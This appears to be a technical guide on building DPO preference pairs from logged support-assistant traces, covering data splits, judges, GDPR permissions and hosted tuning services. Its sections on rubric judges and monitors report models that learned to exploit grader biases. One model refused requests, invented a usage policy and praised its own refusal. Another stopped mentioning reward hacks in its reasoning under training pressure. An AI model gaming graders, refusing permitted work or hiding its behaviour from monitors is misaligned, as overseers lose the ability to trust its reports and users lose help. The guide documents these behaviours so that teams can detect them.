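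*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) forbids background processes so that it doesn't have to save the machine's memory. It runs each attempt in its own small virtual machine, saves the changes to the disk after every turn, and stores each save with the context the model had at that moment. It restarts attempts only between turns. If a model issues three tool calls in one turn, a save made after the second has no matching context, because the model didn't see that call's result before choosing the third.

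When an attempt fails its tests, the same model reads the test results, chooses where to restart and writes a new first turn. On a set of long coding tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 5's solve rate from 46.9% to 82.3%. Across models, the method beat four independent attempts while using 32% to 52% of their tokens. Because the search used the test results, these figures measure how well the method finds successful attempts rather than the model's unaided performance.

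Training on the restarted attempts also helped. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then solved 84.3% of the hard tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software. It solved 74.5% with ordinary restarts from the beginning and 62.7% before training.

A team makes a preference pair from a restart by using the saved context as the prompt, the original turn as the rejected response and the new turn as the chosen one. But the new turn may rely on test results the model couldn't have known at that point. Liu and colleagues leave the review out of the training context and filter the new turns with a judge. A support team would need the same check.

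Live systems have a limit that coding tasks don't, because restoring a disk doesn't recall an email or reverse a payment. The shop would have to restart in a test copy with the order, stock and policy as they were at that step. Its log must therefore include those records, its tool versions and the exact context at each turn, including any shortening of the conversation.

### Keeping only steps that change the result

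*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Critical Step Optimization, a DPO method that builds its pairs from such restarts. The method starts from failed attempts by an 8-billion-parameter research agent. At each step, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposes five alternative actions, then scores these and the original from 0 to 1. If the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65, the alternative replaces the original and the research agent finishes the task itself. The two actions are added to the dataset as a pair only if the agent then succeeds.

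They compared this with three other ways of building pairs for the same agent. The GAIA subset used here has 103 text-only questions that need several steps of research, and XBench-DeepSearch has 100 difficult search tasks.

| Pairs used for training | GAIA | XBench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 23% |
| Claude's successful attempts over the agent's failed ones | 38.9% | 22% |
| Every step, ranked by the judge | 38.9% | 25% |
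| Steps from successful attempts over corresponding steps from failed ones | 44.6% | 24% |
| Verified single steps | 49.5% | 29% |

The lead over the next-best method is about five questions on GAIA and four on XBench-DeepSearch, averaged over three runs. Comparing versions of the method is more informative. Training on the 671 verified pairs gave 49.5% on GAIA, compared with 43.6% for 4,126 pairs chosen by the judge without verification. Dropping the judge and verifying every alternative gave 48.5% with 1,967 pairs, so the judge mainly saved work. Verification added only about 19% to the tokens needed for judging every step.

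One successful continuation doesn't prove that the original action caused the failure. If the agent succeeds in 30% of continuations from a state regardless of its action there, at least one of five continuations will succeed 83% of the time. Requiring a low score for the original action reduces this problem, and running repeated continuations after both actions would reduce it further.

The agent scored 49.5% on GAIA when trained on Claude's successful actions paired with its own failures, against 42.7% when trained on pairs it had written entirely itself. GAIA measures only whether the agent gets the answer, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding that pairs from mixed sources teach a model to recognise the writer. In the experiments behind that finding, the harm appeared in safety tests while scores for general ability held up.

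### Testing each function in a program

Tests can label steps in code more objectively because they can check parts of a program separately. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (Nechnech, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats each function as a step. A large model rewrote known solutions as several functions and wrote tests for each one. The model being trained then filled in the functions eight times per problem. For each problem, the researchers kept at most one program that passed the original tests and at most one that failed.

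They trained on these candidates in three ways. DPO used pairs in which the passing program was preferred to the failing one, KTO used a label for each program as a whole, and the new method, STEP-KTODER, added a KTO loss for every tested function. The table shows the share of problems solved on two of the harder tests.

| Model and test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
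| Qwen 1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 6.8% |
| Qwen 3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8% | 11.5% | 12.2% | 12.8% |
| Qwen 1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2% | 5.6% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen 3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% |

Function labels never did worse than the other methods here, but the gains are small. The paper reports an 11.3% improvement over KTO for the 3-billion-parameter model on BigCodeBench Hard, which is 1.3 percentage points, or two of the 148 problems. Repeating that comparison with three random seeds gave average gains of 1.5 points on BigCodeBench Hard, 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, and almost none on five other tests. The comparison with DPO is less even than the one with KTO, because DPO can only use problems that have both a passing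 and a failing program.

The labels locate faults well. When the researchers replaced the functions that had failed their tests with correct versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing randomly chosen functions repaired 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed repaired 1.2%.

Both levels of feedback were necessary. With function labels alone, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 10.0% of BigCodeBench Hard, less than with KTO. Ignoring cases where a program passed but one of its functions failed gave 11.5%, the same as KTO. Such a function may contain a real bug that the original tests missed.

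An AI judge was a poor substitute for the function tests. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 94% of failing functions but only 52% of passing ones, so it marked many correct functions as faulty. Training on its labels cut the BigCodeBench Hard score by about a quarter, which put it below KTO's. A support team is also better off with a program that reads the resolution field than with a judge that reads a description of it.

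### Tool outputs in the loss

An attempt contains text that the model didn't write, such as search results, order records and error messages. The model needs this text as context for its next action, but the preference loss should skip it. The probability of an attempt shows why:

$$P(\text{attempt}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P_{\text{tool}}(o_t\mid s_t,a_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is the tool's output, and $P_{\text{tool}}$ depends on the tool, not on the model that calls it. The tool terms therefore cancel in the ratio between the policy and the reference model, leaving only the action terms. A program that treats the whole attempt as one text includes the language model's own predictions of the tool outputs, which don't cancel.

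If the log-ratio gap between two attempts is 10 and tool outputs account for 9 of it, the DPO loss with $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.693 to 0.313. If only the actions counted, the loss would be 0.644, because the model's choices have hardly changed. Worse, training raises the probability that the model itself will write text such as "Credit issued", because that output appears in the chosen attempt. Verma warns that agents trained this way invent page contents and confirmation screens. Single-step pairs avoid the problem if the prompt contains all earlier tool outputs and each response contains only an action.

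For longer responses, the training file needs a mask, a list with 1 for each token the model wrote and 0 for every other token. Verma recommends building the mask as the program assembles the attempt, then checking that its length matches the text, that it contains some 1s and that every tool output has 0s. In one case, Qwen3.5's standard conversation format lacked the markers that a popular training library uses to find the model's text. Depending on the version, the library either stopped with an error or returned a mask of all zeros, which left no tokens for the model to train on.

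Supervised fine-tuning may be an exception. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on command-line sessions with and without the tool outputs in the loss. A 4-billion-parameter model solved about 4.5% of test tasks either way. After the same reinforcement learning, it solved 7.2% if it had learned to predict the outputs and 5.6% if it hadn't. For an 8-billion-parameter model, including the outputs lowered single-attempt success from 12.3% to 11.0% but raised the share of tasks solved at least once in 16 attempts from 23.6% to 27.0%.

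A model can learn about the consequences of its actions by predicting what a command will return. A preference loss would instead treat the command outputs in the failed attempt as worse text, even when they are accurate error messages.

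## Which records may be trained on and which must be kept for testing

Training a model on an evaluation record makes that record a much weaker test of the model. For example, the shop could use trace t-4821 as a test by asking version 8 of its assistant the kettle question and checking whether it still promises a refund within 60 days. But if version 8 has trained on a pair built from that trace, it may answer correctly only because it has learned what to write when it sees those words.

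A team can also inflate its test scores without training on the test set. Whenever it uses those scores to choose a margin threshold, a value of $\beta$ or a training checkpoint, it fits the model to that set a little. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true pass rate of 80%, and the team tests them on 200 prompts. Each score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so if the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 84% by luck. The real inflation is smaller because checkpoints tested on the same prompts share some of their errors.

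*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. Meta tested 27 private model variants there before it released Llama 4, and the site let some companies publish only their best result. The usual protection is to choose settings on a separate validation set and avoid repeated tuning on the final test set, as Arabov (2026) also recommends in *Natural Language Processing*.

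### How test records leak into training

| What leaks | Example |
|---|---|
| The same prompt | Another customer sends the kettle question word for word. |
| A near-duplicate | "My toaster came 41 days ago and I haven't opened it. Can I get my money back?" |
| The same conversation or user | A training prompt from later in the kettle conversation includes "It's 30 days for a refund." |
| The scoring rule | The judge that labelled the training pairs also grades the test. |

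Repeated prompts are common. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that Chatbot Arena had sent to their company, Cohere, over several months. Removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20% on average. 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, and counting very similar wording raised this to 9%.

If an assistant passes 80% of new questions and every question with a match in its training file, its test score rises to 81.8% when 9% of the test questions have a match, and to 84% when 20% do. A team could easily mistake either increase for a real improvement.

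Near-duplicate questions should be on the same side of the split, even though they can't share a preference pair. Training on either the 20-day or the 40-day kettle question, for example, may teach the model to recognise the other. If both are in the test set, together they test for memorisation, because a model that has only memorised "store credit" will get the 20-day question wrong.

The refund policy appears in the context of every refund question, so no split can keep it out of training. A model may memorize "30 days" and stop using the retrieved page. The shop can check for this by changing the limit in some test contexts, as it did with its judge.

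Removing duplicates does not fix a leaked scoring rule, because a model that has learned to score well with a particular judge will also do so on prompts it has never seen.

### Splitting before pairs are built

Finished pairs are the wrong unit to split because one prompt can produce several, which may end up in both the training and test sets. When the shop preferred every passing reply to every failing one, the four replies to the kettle question made four pairs: A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D. If the shop randomly puts 10% of all its pairs in the test set, a test pair from this prompt has a 99.9% chance of having at least one of the other three in training.

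Suppose the preference for A over B is in the test set and the other three preferences are in the training set. Training teaches the model to prefer A to D and C to B. The model will then probably rank A above B in the test, even if it has learned nothing about refunds that applies to other customers.

The shop should instead split the original records, in this order:

1. Remove records that it has no permission to use.
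2. Assign each customer, with all of their conversations, to training or testing. A fixed rule based on the account number keeps customers on the same side when the shop makes its next training file.
3. Set a cutoff date. Train on records from before it and test on records from after it.
4. Search for exact and near-duplicate prompts across the split.
5. Sample new replies, label them and build pairs on the training side only.

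A record's date matters because a deployed model always receives questions written after its training data was collected. A random split by customer would let the model train on June complaints about a faulty batch of kettles and then be tested on other complaints about the same batch.

Splitting by both customer and date leaves many records out of both the training and test sets. If the shop assigns 20% of its customers to testing and sets the cutoff three-quarters of the way through a log of 40,000 records, it gets about 24,000 training records and 2,000 test records, assuming that customers are equally active throughout. The other 14,000 come from test customers before the cutoff or training customers after it. The shop can use the later records of its training customers as validation data, but it should keep the earlier records of its test customers out of training.

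A later test set can also contain different kinds of questions. On Chatbot Arena, the share of Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A score on recent records may fall because the questions have changed, so the team should run the old model on the same records for comparison.

Common questions will still appear in both the training and test sets. Deleting them from the test set would leave only unusual requests, which wouldn't represent the shop's customers, and deleting every match from the training set could remove the topics that matter most. It is better to report one score for all test prompts and another for those with no close match in training. The first estimates how well the assistant will do in normal use, and the second shows whether it can handle requests unlike those it was trained on.

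### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Singh and colleagues measured how much a model gains on an evaluation when it trains on data from the same source. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with Chatbot Arena conversations making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples. The rest came from Cohere's mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual tasks. Each run had 1,300 steps of 128 examples.

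They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena users. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. To test the models on data from another source, they used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
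| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate on ArenaHard more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The researchers conclude that the benefits are specific to the Arena and may reflect overfitting. The gain is too large to dismiss, but MMLU is a weak test of how far it generalises, because training on the conversations could make a model better at writing helpful answers everywhere without improving its multiple-choice score. Open-ended requests from another product would have been a better test.

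The experiment ran supervised fine-tuning once per mixture, so it doesn't measure the effect of training on preference pairs from the Arena. A support team would mostly welcome a gain specific to its own customers, but shouldn't present it as evidence that the model has improved in general. The team also still needs unseen records to confirm the gain.

Singh and colleagues also point out that a developer can benefit from evaluation data without training on it directly, by using it to decide how to mix other datasets or as a template for synthetic examples. If the shop shows a language model the test set and asks for 500 similar refund questions, training on those questions leaks the test set.

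### One rubric for labelling and approval

Teams often use the same rubric to label training pairs and to decide whether the tuned model is ready. This keeps the test consistent with the training goal. A team that trains for brevity but tests for thoroughness will reject models that did what they were trained to do. But if the same judge applies the rubric both times, models will score higher for learning the judge's labeling mistakes.

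Suppose the assistant answers correctly 70% of the time both before and after training, and the judge passes all of those answers. The judge also passes wrong answers that cite the policy's date, because they look well researched. Training raises the share of wrong answers that cite the date from 10% to 60%, because the judge preferred such answers when it labelled the training pairs. The judge's pass rate rises from 73% to 88%, with no improvement in correctness.

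*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports this effect in medical and scientific question answering. Every prompt had its own rubric, and a judge decided which criteria each answer met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards and had three stronger models from different companies regrade its answers with the same rubrics.

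At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria the training judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of these criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, roughly equally often. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted answers that were on topic but lacked the required claim. For example, a judge might pass a reply that mentions the 30-day limit when the criterion also requires the store-credit rule. Splitting that criterion in two would probably help. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly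 the same, so a second judge may well share the first one's weaknesses.

A better judge also didn't make up for an incomplete rubric. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models preferred the tuned model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a 1-to-7 scale, the tuned model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

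This likely happened because about 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. A refund rubric with points for the time limit, the store-credit rule and the condition of the goods could similarly teach an assistant to recite the whole policy to everyone.

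These experiments used reinforcement learning. A fixed DPO dataset probably gives a model fewer opportunities to exploit the judge, but repeated rounds of sampling, labelling and training increase those opportunities. The experiments also used the stronger models in place of human experts, so some of the answers those models rejected may have been right.

### Shared criteria and separate checks

The shop can use the same criteria for training and approval as long as a different grader applies them for each. It should also include checks that don't use the rubric.

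| Check before release | What it shares with the labelling process | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| A judge from another developer, using the rubric | The criteria | Errors specific to the labelling judge |
| A judge comparing replies without the rubric | Possibly some judge biases | Faults that the rubric doesn't mention |
| Staff comparing replies without knowing which model wrote them | The criteria and the refund policy | Errors that AI judges have in common |
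| A live experiment with some customers | Nothing, if it measures outcomes such as repeat contacts | Problems that the test prompts don't cover |

When these checks disagree, staff should read some of the replies on which they differ. If the judge with the rubric prefers the new model and the judge without it prefers the old one, averaging the two results would hide the disagreement.

A second judge isn't enough on its own. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate GPT-OSS-120B, used them to train other models, and had GPT-OSS-120B evaluate the results. When the judges gave a score without reasoning first, the trained models' rewards kept rising while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell, which an independent check would have caught.

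GPT-OSS-120B also gave very high scores to the models trained with judges that did reason, but for the wrong reason. One Llama model had learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and add an assessment saying the refusal was appropriate. A person reading a few of the answers would have noticed this at once. GPT-4.1, the default judge for a popular test of creative writing, preferred this model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B are both OpenAI models, so the result doesn't show whether a judge from another company would have done better.

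*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed for planting a known bias in a judge and studying how quickly a model learns to exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that models exploited six of eight planted biases, after between 68 and 478 training steps. An auditing agent without access to the judge flagged all six affected runs, so automated audits can help people decide where to look.

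Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the trained model's prompt, have it write answers, and then compare how likely the model finds those answers with and without the rubric:

$$G = \text{average of } \frac{1}{n}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer. $G$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the model learns to answer as if it could see the rubric. With the weak judge, $G$ stopped improving partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked, while the training judge's scores kept rising until about the end of training. Because $G$ depends on the rubric, it can't reveal faults that the rubric leaves out.

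Human checks can be small, but they need enough replies to show which version is better. If staff compare 200 pairs and prefer the new assistant in 56%, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the two versions could still be equally good. Any prompts the shop then uses to correct the labelling judge become training material, so the next release needs new test prompts.

### When training spoils a monitor

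A training signal can also ruin a check that nobody thought of as a test. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model does.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which the training signal put pressure on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. A monitor that searched for those terms would have shown an apparent improvement in the model's behavior. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, and the share of hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of hacks also grew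 by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training signal, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. So the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change, although a single small run can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

A team building preference pairs could apply the same pressure by accident. Suppose the shop's assistant writes private notes before replying, and a monitor flags notes such as "I haven't checked the delivery date." If the shop marks every flagged trace as rejected and includes the notes in the response, DPO will make that admission less likely. The assistant could learn to check the date, or it could just stop writing that it hasn't. The shop should choose the rejected response based on what the assistant did, leave the notes out of the loss, and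 keep at least one monitor that has no influence on training.

### Permission to train

A record that is suitable for training may still be off limits, because permission to store a conversation or use it to check quality doesn't automatically include permission to train on it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect personal data for specified purposes and not to process it later in ways incompatible with those purposes (Article 5). Companies also need a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's rights don't override (Article 6). When a company relies on consent, customers must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it (Article 7).

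The kettle customer contacted the shop about a refund. Whether the shop may also train on that conversation depends on what it told the customer, which legal basis it relies on and how it protects the data. Each record should therefore list the purposes for which the shop may use it. The shop will be allowed to use some records for testing but not for training. A test set built only from those records might not represent all customers, because customers who refuse training may differ from those who allow it.

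**Personal data.** The shop should remove names, addresses and order numbers before training unless the answer depends on them. Replacing a name with a code doesn't take a record outside the GDPR if someone can still link the code to the person. The shop should also check free text, because customers mention illnesses, relatives and bank details without being asked.

**Deletion requests.** Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. Deleting trace t-4821 from the log would leave copies in every pair made from it, and the customer's details could also remain in the judge's explanations and any rewritten replies. Every pair therefore needs the identifier of its source record, and the shop needs to know which files were used to train each model version.

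Removing the pairs doesn't remove what a trained model has already learned from them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that regulators must assess each case. Authorities can also act against the model itself, as in 2021, when the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos. Regularly retraining from a clean starting model without the deleted records is simpler than trying to remove one person's influence from an existing model.

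**Customer contracts.** If a software company runs the assistant for a shop, Article 28 of the GDPR allows it to process customers' personal data only on the shop's documented instructions. Contracts may also cover confidential business information that isn't personal, such as discount rules. Pooling traces from several shops could train one shop's assistant on another's refund policy, so the software company needs clear agreement from each shop and may have to train separate models.

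**Model providers' terms.** If a stronger model wrote the chosen reply or labelled the pair, its provider may restrict how the shop can use that output. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services or outputs to develop competing models. Whether an in-house support assistant counts as a competitor depends on the exact wording, and even short outputs such as judge verdicts may be covered.

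Open models can have conditions as well. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows developers to use the model's outputs to improve other models, but if they distribute such a model, its name must begin with "Llama". Terms change, so the shop should record which model produced each reply and label, and when, and keep a copy of the terms that applied at the time.

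## A complete conversion worked through with numbers

Suppose the shop has 100,000 logged support answers, including trace t-4821, and wants to use them to train version 8 of its assistant from version 7. The table shows each step from the log to a finished training file. All the rates are invented for illustration, and a real log could lose far more or far fewer records at any step.

| Step | Left | Lost | Reason for the loss |
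|---|---|---|---|
| Logged answers | 100,000 | | |
| Permission | 82,000 | 18,000 | The customer or a contract rules out training. |
| Personal data | 80,000 | 2,000 | The exchange makes no sense without the personal details. |
| Holdout split | 48,000 | 32,000 | 4,000 go to testing and 16,000 to validation; 12,000 early records of test customers stay unused. |
| Deduplication | 40,000 | 8,000 | Another record has the same context. |
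| Possible failures | 5,800 | 34,200 | The judge passes the answer. |
| Full context | 5,220 | 580 | Nobody kept the prompt or policy version. |
| Failures to teach | 2,700 | 2,520 | 1,620 answers were right after all, and 900 failed for reasons outside the model. |
| Second response | 2,600 | 100 | None of sixteen new replies passes. |
| Labels and agreement | 2,200 | 400 | Two judges, each shown both orders, don't always prefer the new reply. |
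| Margin | 2,000 | 200 | The new reply leads by less than 1 point on faithfulness. |
| Topic balance | 1,600 | 400 | Too many pairs teach the assistant to refuse refunds. |
| Export | 1,550 | 50 | The pair is too long for the trainer. |

The finished file has one pair for every 65 logged answers. The largest loss is harmless because it consists of answers that the judge passed.

Although the judge wrongly flags only 5% of good answers, 31% of its flags are false alarms. In this example, the assistant fails in 4,000 of the 40,000 contexts, and the judge catches every failure. It also flags 1,800 of the 36,000 good answers, for a total of 5,800 flags. Without another check, many good answers could enter the file as rejected responses. Staff who spend a minute on each of the 5,220 remaining records need 87 hours to remove the false alarms and sort the real failures by cause.

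The shop has to balance the pairs by what they train the assistant to do, as well as by topic. Of the 2,000 pairs left after the margin filter, 1,100 are about refunds. The correct reply refuses a cash refund in 900 of them and grants one in 200. An assistant trained on all 1,100 might learn to refuse everybody, so the shop keeps 500 of the refusals and all 200 of the approvals.

### How the order of steps changes the result

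Deduplication finds more repeats if personal data is masked first. It should group the repeats instead of deleting all but one. Suppose 600 contexts occur twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. Deleting one copy of each at random would lose about 300 of the wrong answers. Grouping them keeps all 600 and also gives each context a second response without new sampling.

Recovering the context before sampling avoids generating 9,280 replies, 16 for each of the 580 records with missing context, without the right policy or instructions. Sampling only after staff have sorted the failures saves even more generations, since 2,700 contexts need 43,200 and all 40,000 would need 640,000.

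Balancing has to come after filtering because the filters remove more pairs from some topics than from others. If the shop starts with 500 refund pairs and 500 handover pairs, and the filters keep 85% of the refund pairs and 45% of the handover pairs, it ends up with 425 and 225.

If the permission check came last, staff, judges and perhaps an outside model provider would already have processed 18,000 records that the shop had no right to use for this purpose, even though the final count might be almost unchanged.

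### When a prompt or retrieval fix is better

The 900 failures with causes outside the model shouldn't become training pairs. In these cases, the search returned the wrong help page, the page was out of date, or the order system was down. Training the assistant to give the right answer anyway would teach it to ignore its context or guess. OpenAI's guide to choosing a tuning method recommends retrieval for adding new knowledge, and advises against DPO for completely new tasks or tasks without a clear human preference.

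Retrieval is also better for facts that change. If the shop extends its refund period from 30 to 45 days, editing one page corrects the next answer, whereas a model that has memorised the old period needs retraining.

Trace t-4821 is less clear-cut, because the assistant had the right policy but misstated it. An instruction such as "Find the refund period in the policy before you answer" might be enough. The shop can test it by rerunning the 2,700 failing contexts with the new prompt. If most of the replies pass, the shop should adopt the new prompt and tune only on the contexts that still fail. Tuning makes most sense when the model often fails despite clear instructions and the right documents, or when people recognise a better answer but can't write a rule for it.

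### The record before and after

If the new instruction doesn't fix the kettle answer, trace t-4821 stays in the pipeline. The margin filter must then compare the two replies' faithfulness scores, because their average scores are the same.

| Field | Logged record | Finished pair |
|---|---|---|
| Context | System prompt, question, refund policy | The same |
| Chosen response | None | "The 30-day refund period has passed, but you can have store credit until day 90." |
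| Rejected response | The 60-day answer, not yet compared with another | The 60-day answer |
| Evidence | Judge's score of 2, thumbs-down, user's correction | Both judges prefer the chosen reply in both orders; faithfulness 5 against 2 |
| Source | Trace t-4821 | Trace t-4821, customer code c-2290 |
| Permission and split | Training allowed | Training allowed under notice 5; training side |
| Context versions | Policy of 3 March | Policy of 3 March, system prompt 12 |
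| Writers | Assistant version 7 | Version 7 for both; chosen reply is sample 6 of 16 |
| Labelling | One judge | Names and versions of both judges, rubric 4, staff reviewer |
| Processing | None | Pipeline code 31, batch b-07, used to train version 8 |

The last six rows record the pair's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened to it. Suppose the shop discovers that rubric 4 accepted any reply that mentioned store credit, even with the wrong end date. The shop can search for "rubric 4" to find the 340 affected pairs, and the processing field shows that version 8 was trained on them. It can then relabel or remove those pairs and train again from version 7. Without these fields, it would have to recheck all 1,550 pairs.

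### File formats and their limits

The file the shop uploads omits most of this information because OpenAI's format has fields only for the prompt and the two responses. The service trains only on the last assistant message, so a mistake in the second turn needs its own example that ends at that turn. A return that takes six steps can't be submitted as one response. Together AI's *Preference fine-tuning* describes the same three fields and requires exactly one assistant message in each response.

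These formats also cannot record how strong a preference is. Google Cloud's *Prepare preference tuning data for Gemini models* requires a score with each response, but allows only 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. A narrow win therefore gets the same scores as an obvious one, and a team that wants to use graded labels needs its own training code.

Length limits can ruin a valid file without causing an error. According to Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the DPO tool in the open-source training library TRL keeps only the first 1,024 tokens of each combined prompt and response by default. If the system prompt and refund policy take up 1,500 tokens, neither reply reaches the model. The two sides are then identical, and the pair's loss stays at 0.693 throughout training. The shop has to raise the limit and remove pairs that are still too long.

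Hosted services have their own limits:

- Together AI gives each response half the context length in one of its long-context modes, so a 32,000-token model handles 16,000 tokens per side.
- Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* allows 131,072 tokens per example, text only. For billing, it counts the prompt twice. With a 1,500-token prompt and two 60-token replies, 96% of the billed tokens are context.
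- Fireworks AI's current DPO recipe skips pairs that are too long and drops tool definitions. An assistant that looks up orders would therefore train without the list of tools it sees in use.

Together AI says that preference pairs for models that reason before answering should include reasoning in both responses, because training without it can weaken the model's ability to reason. But including the reasoning in the preference loss can teach the model to hide what a monitor looks for. A team without suitable reasoning data can avoid both problems by tuning a model that answers directly.

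### Where a team can train now

OpenAI's tuning service is no longer a practical choice for a new project. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed it to new customers in May 2026, and remaining active customers can start jobs only until January 6, 2027. Tuned versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on January 14, 2027, so a model tuned in early December 2026 would last less than six weeks. OpenAI also scheduled its evaluation platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, so teams had to export any evaluation records stored there before that date.

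Fireworks AI has also stopped accepting new managed DPO jobs, but customers can run DPO through its training interface, where they do more of the set-up themselves.

Other hosted services still offer preference tuning. Google offers it for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite, and Together AI and Amazon's SageMaker offer DPO for open models such as Llama. Thinking Machines supports DPO on its Tinker service, and its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* guide recommends starting with a model whose own responses resemble the preference data. Microsoft announced in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026) that existing customers could keep fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

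A team that owns or rents GPUs can use TRL and keep control of the trained model. TRL also has a loss for noisy labels and can train on single responses marked true or false, so records without a second response can still be useful.

Several providers recommend supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses before DPO. This step matters most when those responses came from a person or a model other than the one being trained. In the shop's file, version 7 generated every chosen reply, so fine-tuning first may add little.

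### Checks before release

**Length and source.** The shop first compares the chosen replies in its file with the rejected ones. If the chosen reply is longer in 70% of pairs, the assistant may learn to write more. Sixteen samples often include several passing replies, so the shop can choose one closer in length to the rejected reply. The kettle pair is already close, with 15 words against 19. If older versions of the assistant wrote some of the rejected replies, the model could learn to recognise those versions' style, so the shop can replace these replies with failed samples from version 7 and repeat the comparison.

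**A small trial run.** Training on about 300 pairs takes little compute and can expose mistakes in the file. The loss should start at 0.693 and then fall. The shop should also track the log-probabilities of the chosen replies, because Hugging Face notes that DPO usually works by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. Reading 50 new replies will reveal problems that don't show up in these metrics.

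Training tools report held-out preference accuracy, which is how often the log-ratio is higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one. Without the balancing step, the 16,000 validation records would yield roughly 670 pairs. At 75% accuracy, the margin of error on that many pairs is about 3 percentage points.

Like a falling DPO loss, this measure can look good while the assistant still gives the wrong answer. If the chosen kettle reply's log-probability rises from −20 to −19 and the rejected one's falls from −15 to −15.5, the pair counts as correct, even though the assistant is still about 33 times as likely to write the rejected reply as the chosen one. The shop therefore also needs to generate new replies and grade them.

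**Refusals and facts.** The overall score can hide a harmful change in behaviour. In this invented test, half of 400 customers are entitled to a refund:

| | Version 7 | Version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants a refund that is due | 96% | 85% |
| Correctly declines one that isn't due | 86% | 97% |
| All answers correct | 91% | 91% |

Version 8 makes fewer false promises but turns away more customers who are owed refunds. The shop should add pairs in which the preferred response grants a refund, then train again. A provider's own checks won't detect this problem. OpenAI, for example, tests tuned models in 13 safety categories, such as threats and instructions for self-harm, and tells customers to run their own evaluations for their use case.

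The shop can then run a limited live test, giving version 8 to a small random group of customers and measuring how many have to contact the shop again. Detecting even a small improvement takes a lot of data. If 20% of customers currently return with the same problem, the shop needs about 6,000 customers on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 18%. It should be ready to switch back to version 7 if complaints or false promises rise.

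### Teaching assistants' choices at Stanford

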